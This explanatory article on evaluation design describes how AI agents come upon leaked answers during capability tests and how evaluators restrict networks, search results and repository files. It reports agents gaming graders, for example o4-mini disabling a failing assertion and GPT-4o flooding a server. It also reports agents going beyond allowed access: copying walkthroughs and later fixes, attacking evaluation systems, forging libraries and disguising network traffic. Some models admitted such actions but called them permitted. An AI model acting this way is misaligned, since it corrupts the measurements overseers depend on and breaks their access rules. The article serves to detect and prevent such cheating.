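# Controlling what AI agents can look up during capability evaluations

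## What an agent evaluation measures and how outside information distorts it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. In older evaluations, a language model answers questions, as in a written exam, and a program or a person marks the answers. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it submits an answer or runs out of time. With tools, an agent can attempt much harder tasks than a written exam can include. Tools also complicate the test, because a tool that helps an agent work on a problem may also expose the solution.

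The harness is the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and collects its answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) splits this into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the whole test, and an agent harness, which lets the model act as an agent. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together. The transcript records every message, tool call and tool result in a run, along with any visible reasoning. A grader, usually automatic, turns the result into a score.

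For example, SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real bug fixes from twelve public Python projects. The agent receives the project's code as it stood before the fix, along with the text of the bug report (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The evaluator withholds the human programmer's fix and the tests that came with it. The agent explores the code, edits it and submits a patch. The grader then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

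Research questions work differently. The usual example is BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to check. An invented question in its style is "Which botanist taught at a provincial school before 1900, described a moss from Madeira and later lost a lawsuit over a greenhouse?" The agent searches, opens pages, combines what it finds and submits a name, which the grader compares with a stored answer. A correct name gets the same grade whether the agent pieced it together from three archives or read it off a page that reprints the benchmark, and only the transcript can show which happened.

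### From a score to a capability

Evaluators run SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs that volunteers have already repaired, to learn how an agent would do on a bug that is still open or a question nobody has answered yet. AI 800-3, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. If an agent copies an answer, its benchmark accuracy is still formally correct, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy is too high.

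In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain makes the same point about a model from his own company, the coding-tool maker Cursor. He writes that the model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark was real only in the sense that the harness produced it, and that it mixed coding ability with access to known fixes. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with the answer key, and who can't be told apart by their marks alone.

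Whether a piece of information undermines the inference depends on the situation the test represents. Some bug reports in SWE-bench Verified already suggest a fix, which Aleithan and colleagues called a "solution leak". Brand and Denain disagree. They argue that real bug reports often contain suggested fixes, and many projects ask for them, so an agent that uses one is doing what a programmer would do. That seems right for a test of everyday bug fixing, but it would be wrong for a test of unaided diagnosis. A leak is therefore information that reveals a task's solution and that the evaluator did not intend the agent to have.

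### Three routes by which answers arrive

Outside information distorts an evaluation most directly when the agent finds published copies of the test. Benchmark makers release their questions so that others can reproduce results, and copies spread. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The official copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, is behind an access gate, but other users had uploaded open copies that included the answers. The agents retrieved such copies for about 3% of the questions. In one transcript, the agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

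Test material also includes solutions that people write up afterwards. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described such cases in December 2025 after searching its own old transcripts. Cybench, one of the benchmarks it used, reuses challenges from hacking competitions where competitors must extract a secret string, the "flag", from a vulnerable system. Competitors often post walkthroughs online. OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded one, searched it for the characters that begin flags in that competition, and submitted the match.

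A second source of answers is material published after the event on which a task is based, even if none of it mentions the benchmark. The evaluator asks the agent to act as though the event had not happened yet, but the agent can look up what happened online. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 fetched the current code of a library from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and read how the maintainers had fixed the bug it was supposed to fix. In other runs, o3 installed the newest release with an ordinary package manager and read the source there. Agents had internet access so that they could install the software their tasks required, and that access also let o3 find the fix.

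Forecasting tests have the same weakness. In these tests, the model must predict an outcome that is already settled, using only information that was public beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes an article dated January 2024 that passed a search engine's date filter even though it contained news of the Nobel Peace Prize announced in October 2024. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that pages that passed Google's date filter directly revealed the answer to 41% of 393 forecasting questions.

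The remaining route needs no internet access, because the answer is already inside the test environment. A code project usually comes with its git history, the log of every change its programmers made, and a careless copy includes changes from after the bug report. Jain found agents that searched this log for the later fix and applied it. SWE-bench's makers have since removed the later changes from their images, but Cursor's copies predated that update. In a simpler accident at CAISI, a configuration file that agents could open contained a Cybench solution string.

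Environments can also reveal that an answer exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug and failed, because the installed version of jq already included the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution. A clue from one route can thus lead an agent to try another, and disconnecting the network still leaves whatever information is in the files.

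### Contamination and cheating

Evaluators have given these events different names, and the names do not cover the same cases. Han and colleagues coined "search-time contamination" and defined it in two ways. In their abstract, it occurs when retrieval brings up a source that contains the test question, or a near-duplicate, alongside its answer. Their formal definition is broader and requires only that the retrieved material contain clues about the answer because it derives from the evaluation set. A forum thread that discusses a test question and hints at the solution meets only the formal definition.

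Even the looser wording misses bug fixes on GitHub, because SWE-bench derives from them rather than the other way around. The order of publication hardly matters to someone running a test. In practice, the term means a leak that reaches the agent through its search or browsing tools during the test.

CAISI's term, "solution contamination", is broader. It applies when an agent solves a task by accessing information that goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what the realistic setting would offer. The information can come from any source, including web pages, git logs and stray configuration files. In CAISI's overview, Hamin and Edelman classify it as a form of "evaluation cheating", in which a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST's *Background* to the same work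 adds that the model need not have broken an explicit rule or understood that the solution was unwelcome; validity depends on the evaluator's intent.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says a model cheats when it takes an action that is out of scope for the task or that the rules disallow, in order to reach a goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The label does not imply an intention to deceive. Contamination can occur without cheating. Suppose the rules permit web search, and an ordinary query about a disease returns a page with the test question and its answer. The evaluation is contaminated as soon as the page arrives, though the agent has done nothing out of scope. Whether submitting the found answer then counts as cheating depends on the rules for handling such a page.

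AISI also counts attempts that fail. One model was given a task that a configuration error had made impossible. It wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. No information leaked, so no score changed, but the episode is still cheating under AISI's definition. A rate of attempted cheating from AISI and a rate of successful cheating from CAISI therefore measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

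The table applies the three definitions to six cases, with search-time contamination in its practical sense and cheating in the British one.

| What happens | Search-time contamination | Solution contamination | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permitted search happens to return the question with its answer, and the agent uses it | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The agent looks up the benchmark by name, against the rules, and copies the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
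| The agent copies the fix from leftover git history | No | Yes | Yes, if the rules or the task's scope exclude it |
| The agent attacks the grading system and gets nothing | No | No | Yes |
| The agent disables a check so that the tests pass | No | No | Yes |
| The model remembers the answer from training | No | No | No |

The last two rows need separate names. Training contamination means that test material was in the model's training data before the test began. CAISI points out that a leak during the test can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model, so the model could not have trained on it. Conversely, a model with no tools can recite test material it absorbed in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses this recitation to detect contamination. Its method lets a model keep generating after it has answered a question, then checks whether the extra text reproduces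 other questions from the same test set.

The meaning of "leakage" also varies. *Glasseek* (2026), a work on training and testing search agents, uses "external leakage" only for answers retrieved from the web and treats answers learned in training as a separate problem. The reviewing instructions in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) count training contamination as a special case of leakage. Keeping the two separate is better practice because they need different remedies. For example, blocking a website doesn't stop an agent from using an answer it memorized in training.

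Grader gaming means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended task, and it requires no outside information. On a benchmark where the agent must exploit a specific software flaw to disable a server, CAISI saw GPT-4o send an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only that the server was down. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini switched off a failing assertion (a built-in check) instead of fixing the bug. An agent can also combine a leak with gaming. Jain reports one that obtained hidden test files and then wrote the expected error message directly into the code.

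### How much a page gives away

Han and colleagues detected contamination by matching web addresses, but a match does not prove that the agent opened the page or that the page showed an answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines three levels of contamination. An invented exam question can illustrate all three. A 34-year-old beekeeper develops a rash and joint pain two weeks after a course of antibiotics, and the agent must choose the diagnosis from four options.

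- **Benchmark-metadata leakage** arises at the search stage. The results point to the benchmark itself, through its name, a question number or its hosting page. Here the agent searches for the symptoms and the third result is a link to a dataset called "clinical-exam-test-split". It has not opened the link.
- **Question-context leakage** occurs when the agent retrieves the question's exact wording or its source passage without the answer. The agent opens a student forum where someone has pasted the beekeeper question and nobody has replied.
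- **Answer leakage** occurs when the retrieved content holds both the question and its correct answer. The agent opens a set of revision flashcards with the beekeeper on one side and "serum sickness-like reaction" on the other.

Wang and colleagues assign these labels to single steps, so one run can show all of them. The severity order ranks exposure, and the measured effects do not rise steadily with it. Across their six medical benchmarks, only answer leakage was consistently associated with higher accuracy. Metadata leakage on its own was mostly associated with a lower chance of reaching the right answer, possibly because agents search longer on questions they find hard and so encounter more material of every kind.

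An agent can see an answer without relying on it to pass. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* scores runs from 0 to 3 and uses the top two scores to make this distinction. A run scores 2 if the agent reached disallowed content that was not enough to pass the task, and 3 if it reached the true answer and passed as a result. It is hard to establish from a transcript that the agent passed because it reached the answer, as a small calculation shows.

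### A score of 60 with five copied answers

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a reviewer who reads the transcripts finds that it copied 5 of the 60 answers from leaked material. The other 55 it earned. Its unaided score, meaning its score with the same tools but without the leaks, is not simply 55, because the agent might have solved some of the 5 anyway. If it would have solved a share *p* of them, the unaided score is

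55 + 5*p*,

which is 55 when *p* is 0 and 60 when *p* is 1. Score inflation, the part of the score that would disappear with the leaks, is 5 × (1 − *p*), or anything from 0 to 5 points.

Neither end of the range is a safe default. In the transcript from Han and colleagues, the agent's own answer was wrong and the copied label was right, so the agent got the point only because of the leak. But when Anthropic revised its published BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6, it reran 11 flagged problems with the leaks removed, and the model still answered 8 correctly. At that rate, 8/11, the agent in the example would score about 58.6, though a rate from one model on one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

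The range also assumes that the reviewer found every copied answer. If two more went unnoticed among the 55, the floor drops to 53. A second assumption is that no leak made the agent lose a point. Wang and colleagues saw websites list a question's answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which at first led their agent to the wrong choice. The agent often recovered within a turn or two, but an agent that submitted the wrong letter at once would lose a task it might have solved alone. Its unaided score could then be above 60.

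## Deciding which information the agent may use

What counts as a leak depends on the evaluator's intention, so the evaluator has to settle it before the first run and turn it into access rules, which state the tools, sites, files and kinds of information the agent may use. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from January 2026, introduced a draft guide in which evaluators set objectives and choose a benchmark before running the test. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that under the draft, evaluators should state both the intended use of a measurement and the capability being measured, and that the draft treats internet access as an especially consequential choice.

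The decision starts with the claim that the score should support. Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that an agent can build an attack on a newly disclosed software flaw from a short description. In the real setting, a skilled attacker has a computer, the internet and the description a day or two after the disclosure, before anyone has published a working attack. The attacker would install software tools, read manuals and, if the program is open source, study its code, so the agent may legitimately use outside information in the same ways.

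The evaluator allows a source if the person in the real setting could have it. This includes manuals and source code but not finished attack code, which the agent can find only because the test reuses an old flaw that other people have since worked out how to exploit. CAISI also uses a comparison with a realistic setting to define solution contamination.

Whether to allow a piece of information can depend on the claim being tested. If the evaluator wants to know what an agent could do today to servers that still lack an old security fix, allowing published attack code makes the test realistic, because real attackers can download it too.

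### Four regimes

After sorting the sources, the evaluator decides how much outside information the agent may use, from none to all of it.

| Regime | What the agent can use | What a score can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | The task text only | A claim about what the model knows and can work out unaided | Work that people normally do with references looks harder than it is |
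| Offline with local tools | Task files, installed software and a command line | A claim about solving problems with fixed equipment | A missing package can cause a failure, and answers may remain in the files |
| Allowlisted sites | Local tools and the sites on a list | A claim about working with chosen references | The list may omit a useful site or include one that hosts answers |
| Open web | Local tools and anything public | A claim about working with whatever a person could look up | Published answers are within reach |

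The open web can also lower a score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, a set of open-web questions, and attributes five of them to broken tasks rather than to the agents. The causes included dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors.

A score under one access regime can't replace a score under another. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compared models on search benchmarks with and without their tools. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 closed-book and 69.8 with search, a gain of 49.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score of the models tested but gained only 28.5 points from search. An evaluator who ranked these two models by closed-book score would learn little about which benefits more from search.

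CAISI chose its regimes by looking at how agents had used internet access in its old runs. They mostly used it to install software packages, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. On cybersecurity challenges, they also read documentation and "cheat sheets" for programming languages and consulted FactorDB, a public table of large numbers and their factors. Some cryptography puzzles encrypt a message using the product of two secret primes, and anyone who learns the primes can decrypt it. CAISI counted the FactorDB lookup as legitimate, but the case is borderline because FactorDB accepts entries from its users, and a past competitor may have uploaded the factors of the number used in the challenge.

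CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but in cyber evaluations it allows package installation and access to a selected list of domains. The difference makes sense given the logs. On coding tasks, the main legitimate use of the internet was installing packages, which an evaluator can do in advance, and o3 had used the package manager as one way to reach a published fix. On cyber tasks, agents had a wider range of legitimate uses for the internet, so running fully offline would have blocked more of them.

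The benefit of going offline is small in CAISI's data, though. NIST reports that lookups produced the solution in at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs and 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Those figures come from older models, and CAISI found only o3 and GPT-5, which it counts among the more recent and capable of them, solving Cybench challenges this way. The case for going offline therefore depends on the restriction having few drawbacks and on the expectation that newer agents will search more effectively.

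### Reading without downloading

An evaluator can also set separate rules for reading and downloading. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, under a policy called "open book, fixed toolbox". The agent may search and read pages from a stored snapshot of the web that ends on 1 October 2026. It may not download packages, code, data or models, and has to build with the tools and files already in its environment. Each run is limited to 50 searches and 100 page requests.

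The policy restricts how the agent gets material more than what it may learn. The page tool returns text, and Cole and colleagues count the reuse of public methods and code as legitimate. An agent may therefore retype an algorithm it finds on a page, but it can't install the finished library. The score measures how well the agent adapts known methods with a fixed set of tools, so it would be a poor guide to the agent's performance in a workplace where engineers install whatever software they like.

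Open reading suits these tasks because no published solution is good enough to copy. Where a public tool came close to the task, the task authors ran it from start to finish. None scored above 0.259, where 1 is the estimated ceiling, although the task versions in these trials differed from the final ones. The snapshot also predates the tasks' release, so the benchmark's own files don't appear in the search results.

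Cole and colleagues then measured how access to search affected reward. Five models attempted every task eight times with search and eight times without. The mean reward was 0.003 higher with search (95% interval −0.011 to 0.018). Only 13% of runs under the ordinary prompt used the web, so this difference estimates the effect of offering search rather than the effect of using it.

In a follow-up on five tasks, the researchers told two models to research prior work before writing any code, and gave a comparison group the same instruction without web access. This time the agents searched in 79 of 80 runs, and the mean difference between the groups was still zero, give or take 0.035. The agents mostly looked up details, such as the syntax of an instruction, and rarely needed the web for ideas. Of 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline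 runs.

Blocking web access would therefore change little on these tasks. That result depends on how the tasks were selected, because reviewers accepted a task only if adapting public work left substantial engineering to do. It doesn't apply to a benchmark of obscure facts.

### When a source article is a leak

A research benchmark tests how well an agent finds pages, so a rule against finding the answer would defeat its purpose. Dong and colleagues recommend allowlists for benchmarks that run on their own closed copies of websites. For benchmarks that use the live web, they treat lookup as part of the capability and ask for dates on the tasks and the stored answers.

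Their advice does not cover the article a question writer worked from. The invented question about the botanist with the moss and the greenhouse lawsuit, for example, might come from a biography on a local history site that mentions every clue. An agent that opens the biography has everything it needs to answer.

Under Han and colleagues' formal definition, this page is not contamination, because the biography predates the test and does not derive from it. But Wang and colleagues treat a question's source passage as leakage.

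The evaluator can resolve most such cases by asking whether the page would exist when a real user needed the answer. The biography would, so the agent may read it. A page that reprints the benchmark question would not, and neither would a blog post describing how someone solved it.

The same test gives a different result for the beekeeper with a rash and joint pain. Suppose that exam question came from a published case report. A doctor seeing a new patient can consult a textbook chapter on drug reactions, but no journal has yet published that patient's diagnosis, so the case report is a leak and the chapter is not. Wang and colleagues' stricter label fits the medical benchmarks they worked with better than it would fit the botanist example.

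The test leaves a problem when the evaluation is meant to show that an agent can combine evidence. An author may write a question that requires one fact from each of three archives, and a historian may then publish all three facts in one article. A real user could find that article, so it isn't a leak, but a correct answer no longer shows that the agent can combine sources. The evaluator should then replace the question or narrow the claim to finding answers, rather than ban the article, because a research test shouldn't require the agent to avoid good research.

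### Realism and validity

Every restriction takes away something a real user might have, so it can make an agent look weaker than it is. CAISI accepts that for some tasks full internet access may be necessary, or may be the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's capabilities. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AISI gave agents open internet access in some of its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it too, and because it wanted to know the most the models could do. If a test exists to warn a government about dangerous capabilities, underestimating them may be worse than overestimating them.

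The validity argument against open access is that, besides making a test more realistic, it can give the agent help that a real attacker would not have. When a test is built from old competition challenges, walkthroughs for them are often online. A human attacker can also use the internet, but will not find a walkthrough there for breaking into the company they have chosen. NIST describes this as a problem of external validity, meaning whether a result will hold outside the test. It also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalize models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

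An invented example shows how both sides can be right. An agent attempts 40 hacking challenges and solves 16 offline, or 40%. On the open web it solves the same 16 and 9 more, or 62.5%. The transcripts show that it solved 6 of the extra 9 with packages and documentation and copied the other 3 from walkthroughs. If it would have failed those 3 without the walkthroughs, the success rate that applies to real targets is 22 of 40, or 55%. The offline test therefore understates the agent's capability by 15 percentage points, and the open test overstates it by 7.5.

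An allowlist would give 55% in this example if it included every site the agent needed for the 6 legitimate solutions. That is hard to ensure, because the evaluator has to guess in advance what a resourceful agent will find useful. For a claim about maximum capability, it is sensible to run the test with the allowlist and again on the open web, then read the transcripts of tasks that the agent solved only on the open web. For a comparison between models, a fixed list matters more, even if it lowers every score somewhat.

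Open access also creates a security risk. In its August 2026 incident report, AISI said that it would no longer allow internet access by default and would instead require a justification for it.

### Turning the decision into rules

The agent can follow the evaluator's decision only if the prompt states it. CAISI found that it had never told models on Cybench that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs online, so a model that did so defeated the purpose of the test without breaking any written rule.

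CVE-Bench's rules had a gap, but they were also too strict. The agent receives a known vulnerability, identified by its number in the public CVE catalogue, and must use it to cause a particular effect on a server, such as making the server stop responding. The old prompt limited the agent to the information, files and machines that came with the task, and told it not to look up public exploits or further details of the vulnerability. Read literally, this also banned the target program's source code. CAISI did not object to agents downloading that code, since human researchers often do the same.

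The new rule permits the agent to download and inspect the source code. It still forbids looking up additional information about the vulnerability, such as detailed analyses or exploit code, and the phrase "or through any tool" extends that ban to every tool the agent has. The score now better reflects the capability CAISI wanted to measure, which is working out an attack from a description and the code. Under the old wording, the score also reflected how literally each model interpreted the prompt.

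CAISI's second new rule requires the agent to cause the effect by exploiting the described vulnerability, and warns that any other method will count as a failure. The old prompt did not require this, and several models had disabled servers by other means, including GPT-4o, which sent an endless stream of random data. Under the new rule, a pass means that the agent can exploit the described vulnerability, not just that it can make the server fail somehow.

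A hypothetical example illustrates both effects. Suppose two equally skilled agents can each exploit the intended flaw in 6 of 15 tasks, but need the source code for 2 of the 6. Under the old rule, the agent that obeys it solves 4 tasks, or 27%, and the one that ignores it solves 6, or 40%. If the second agent also floods 3 other servers until they stop, it scores 9 of 15, or 60%. Under the new rules both agents score 40%, but only if someone enforces the rules, since the automatic scorer still checks only whether a server is down.

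When AISI asked models about actions it had classified as cheating, they often admitted the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. Explicit rules remove that explanation, but they don't guarantee compliance. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

CAISI advises evaluators to state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others. It now puts these rules in clearly labelled blocks that contain no hints or suggestions. The reviewers' automated system also raised fewer false alarms once the new prompts stated the rules as CAISI meant them.

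### Revising the rules after a pilot

Evaluators can't list every legitimate use in advance, so they should run a small pilot before the runs that count. Suppose that in 20 pilot runs of a cyber test, the agent makes 100 requests to outside sites: 72 package downloads, 17 visits to documentation, 6 lookups in a factor table, 3 visits to walkthroughs and 2 to an unanticipated site for decoding scrambled text. The first three groups confirm the draft rules. The evaluator should explicitly ban walkthroughs and check how the agent reached them. To decide on the decoding site, the evaluator considers the real setting. A human competitor would surely use such a site, so the evaluator adds it to the list of permitted uses.

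The total number of requests can be misleading, so it helps to count the affected runs too. The 3 walkthrough visits could have come from one run, which is 5% of runs, or from three, which is 15%. The failed runs also need reading, because if an agent gave up when it couldn't get a forbidden package, the rule may be too strict.

Evaluators can also use a pilot to look for loopholes deliberately. Before accepting a task, Cole and colleagues ran agents with explicit instructions to maximize the score without doing the intended engineering, in some cases giving them the grader's source code. Such runs can reveal loopholes that the rules and environment leave open, even if agents don't attempt them in ordinary pilot runs.

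When the rules change, the evaluator should start the count again and not combine the pilot scores with later ones. The same applies when a newer model finds a use for its access that earlier models did not, which is why CAISI plans to keep monitoring the connections that agents attempt. CAISI also asks benchmark developers to publish the intended access and rules with the tasks. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading their posted transcripts.

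## Restricting network access, search results and files

An agent can break a rule it has read, so evaluators also limit what it can reach. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a test of a written rule on its own at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. One version of Poolside's model often copied published fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt forbidding this. In early tests, the model copied fixes less often but did not stop.

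Evaluators can put technical limits on an agent's network connection, its search results and the files in its environment, but limiting one does not limit the other two.

### Cutting the connection

An agent's commands normally run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The strictest network rule blocks all of the container's outside connections. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes offline containers that already include the software each task needs.

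The model usually runs on its developer's servers, so some part of the system has to stay online. In Hawk, the system that the evaluation organization METR uses to run its tests, the harness sits outside the container and makes every call to the model, so the container doesn't need a connection to the model (METR, *Sandbox Network Isolation*). Other coding agents run inside the container and contact the model from there. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, let the container reach only the model's address.

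Cutting network access does not remove information already in the container. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in offline containers, calls sealing the network "necessary but not sufficient".

Closing the network can also change how agents cheat. Dan and colleagues found that agents that couldn't download a library sometimes built a fake one or altered the copy on the machine. Their solutions passed the tests in the agent's own container but failed when the graders applied only the agent's code changes to a fresh container, which didn't have the forged files. An evaluator who closes the network should therefore also grade in a fresh container, although that won't catch a fake library inside the submitted code.

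A restriction that is too tight shows in the transcripts as repeated failed installations.

### Allowing selected sites

An allowlist limits the agent to sites the evaluator has approved. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AISI, can run its containers under Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. The evaluator lists the permitted sites under `allowDomains` in the task's settings. In METR's setup, a container without this list can reach only an internal address-lookup service and the task's other containers, while an asterisk gives it access to the whole internet. The network software enforces the list outside the container, so the agent can't get around it by changing settings inside the container.

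Entries on the list of allowed sites must match host names exactly. According to the *Network Policy* documentation for Harbor, another framework for running agents, an entry for "example.com" does not cover "www.example.com". Downloads from Hugging Face pass through hosts with other names, so a download can fail partway if only the main site is on the list.

Settings can also allow more network access than the evaluator intended. Many tasks use several containers, for example one for the agent and one for a server it must attack. In Hawk's standard mode, if one container gets general internet access, the others get it too, except any that the evaluator has cut off completely.

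A bigger weakness is that permission usually covers a whole site, and GitHub hosts both the tools a task needs and the fixes the agent shouldn't see. When Adams and colleagues tried to block GitHub, they found that the programs that set up the agent and graded its work needed the site to install software, and that agents had good reasons to read other projects' code there.

Separate rules for setup, the agent's work and grading solve the first problem. Harbor lets evaluators set these rules and won't start a run on a system that can't enforce them. Dan and colleagues open the network for setup, close it while the agent works and reopen it for grading.

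METR can permit particular paths within a site, so that an agent can read one organization's repositories on GitHub but not the project under test. This requires a proxy, a program that relays and inspects each request. Some ordinary programs don't use the proxy, so they can't reach even the permitted pages.

Logs show that with the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Pro V2 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the repository the task came from. Dan and colleagues report that their network restrictions prevented all of these contacts and downloads. The restrictions also blocked a request to a package service that a Gemini model had disguised as traffic to the model's address.

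A network blocklist is weaker because the agent can go elsewhere. When GitHub was blocked, agents at Poolside tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries (services from which programmers install software). Not all of these attempts worked.

### Package mirrors fixed to a date

Jain's stricter harness allows network access only to package registries, a control he calls "best-effort". Registries can still contain the answer. In a CAISI evaluation, o3 found a published fix by installing a library's newest release.

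An evaluator can prevent an agent from downloading later package releases by giving it a local mirror of the registry that leaves out everything released after a chosen date. Suppose a bug affects version 4.2 of a library, and the maintainers fixed it in version 4.3, released on 10 June 2021. A mirror that stops at 9 June offers version 4.2 and every other package as it stood that day.

The mirror's date has to suit each task. If the benchmark also includes a bug that the maintainers fixed in 2019, the same mirror may contain the fix. The evaluator can keep a separate mirror for each date, or keep one and remove the newer releases of the projects under test. Removing releases takes less storage but can break other packages that depend on them. If the mirror's date is too late, the installation log will show a version newer than the task.

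Some benchmarks block package downloads. The scripts in *Active SWE*, a collection of bug-fixing tasks, switch off the package manager's online index. This prevents routine downloads, but the agent may be able to change a setting inside the container, so it is a weaker barrier than a network rule.

### Search tools that the provider runs

Network rules around the container can't block a search tool that the model's provider runs. The harness sends the conversation to the provider, whose servers run the search, fetch the pages and pass the results to the model. The evaluator's network carries only the connection to the model, which the evaluator has to allow. The agent can therefore read the web even when its container is fully offline.

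Only the provider's own filters then apply, and these vary. In mid-2025, Han and colleagues mainly used Perplexity agents because Perplexity's interface let them block sites, permit only chosen sites and set date limits. They also tried Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents, but their public interfaces had too few filters for the team to repeat the experiments. Providers change their filters, so an evaluator should check them before each round of tests.

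Evaluators can detect this gap when the transcript contains web pages that don't appear in their own network log. Dan and colleagues avoid it by disabling web tools that run outside the container. If the test requires search, evaluators can replace the provider's tool with one that sends every query through their own server, and apply the filters there. The score then measures the model's performance with that search tool, which may be better or worse than the one customers get.

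### Filtering what a search returns

Site blocklists remove every result from named sites. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. But they point out that research papers and other sites can contain the same questions and answers. Jain describes an agent that found a SWE-bench task's hidden tests and correct fix on a mirror page. New copies can also appear after the evaluator writes the list.

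Sometimes the answer is on a site unrelated to the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, includes one in which the agent must extract a player's moves from a video of the text adventure *Zork*. Adams and colleagues show a run in which GPT-5.4 searched for the moves on a site where players record how fast they finished a game. A list of sites that host benchmarks would not have included that site.

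Text filters check a page's content instead of its address. A simple filter drops any page that shares a long run of words with the test question, so it can catch a copy of the question on an unknown site, but it misses translations, screenshots and paraphrases. A forum post with the question "Who was the moss collector with the greenhouse court case?" shares almost no wording with the test question about the botanist, but a reply could name him.

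A stricter filter catches more copies but also removes more legitimate pages. Suppose an evaluator tries two settings on 50 known copies and 50 useful sources. A filter that needs eight matching words in a row removes 41 of the copies and 2 of the sources. One that needs only five removes 46 copies and 11 sources. The stricter setting may suit an exam whose questions need little research. It could make a research benchmark's questions impossible to answer, especially if the question writer borrowed a phrase from the page the agent is supposed to find.

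Date filters remove pages newer than a chosen day. Han and colleagues set theirs to the day before each benchmark's release, assuming that no one needs later pages to answer the questions. Perplexity's filter relies on the date recorded for each page, and pages without one may get through. An old page can also keep its address and date after someone rewrites the text or adds a comment with the answer. In the forecasting tests, Google's date filter let later information through.

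Any of these filters must also cover the tool that opens pages, or the agent can skip the search and go straight to an address it already knows. To test the filters, the evaluator can search for several test questions word for word and read the results. If a page reprints a question, the filters have missed at least one copy.

### Later fixes in the repository

In September 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents were finding later versions of the code in the repository's own git history.

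Git stores each saved version of a project as a commit. To build a task, benchmark makers usually copy the whole repository and reset it to the commit before the fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that the fix remains in the copy because a reset changes which version the user sees but keeps the later commits in storage. Deleting the branches that lead to those commits doesn't erase the commits either. Git discards them only when it cleans up its storage, and by default it keeps recent ones.

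CAISI searched its own logs for the same behavior. It found runs in which Claude Opus 4 viewed later commits, but none in which the model saw the official fix for its task.

Poolside noticed the leak when a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. The model made no similar gain on other benchmarks. Adams and colleagues traced the jump to later commits in the task containers and then found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench. SWE-bench Multilingual's makers had removed other branches but left version tags that could lead to a fix. SWE-PolyBench's published containers did not have the leak, but new containers built with its code would.

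Evaluators differ in how much history they remove. Epoch AI deletes everything after the original bug report and keeps the earlier commits, which a programmer would have had at the time. Jain deletes the whole history, starts a new repository with a single commit and restores the original only for grading. His method is easier to check, because any second commit at the start of a run is an error. But it prevents agents from using old commits to find out when and why a bug appeared, as programmers often do.

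### Other copies and stray answers

After the history is cleaned, the container may still hold a repaired version of the project elsewhere. A package manager can install one while the evaluator builds the environment, or during the run if downloads are possible. At CAISI, o3 tried to make the tests use a newer installed release instead of the code it was supposed to fix, but this never worked. The evaluator should check every installed copy of the project and remove any that is newer than the version in the task.

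Gui tested agents on 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with the network blocked and all later project history erased. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, first in the repository and then elsewhere on the disk. Most of these attempts were on the hardest tasks.

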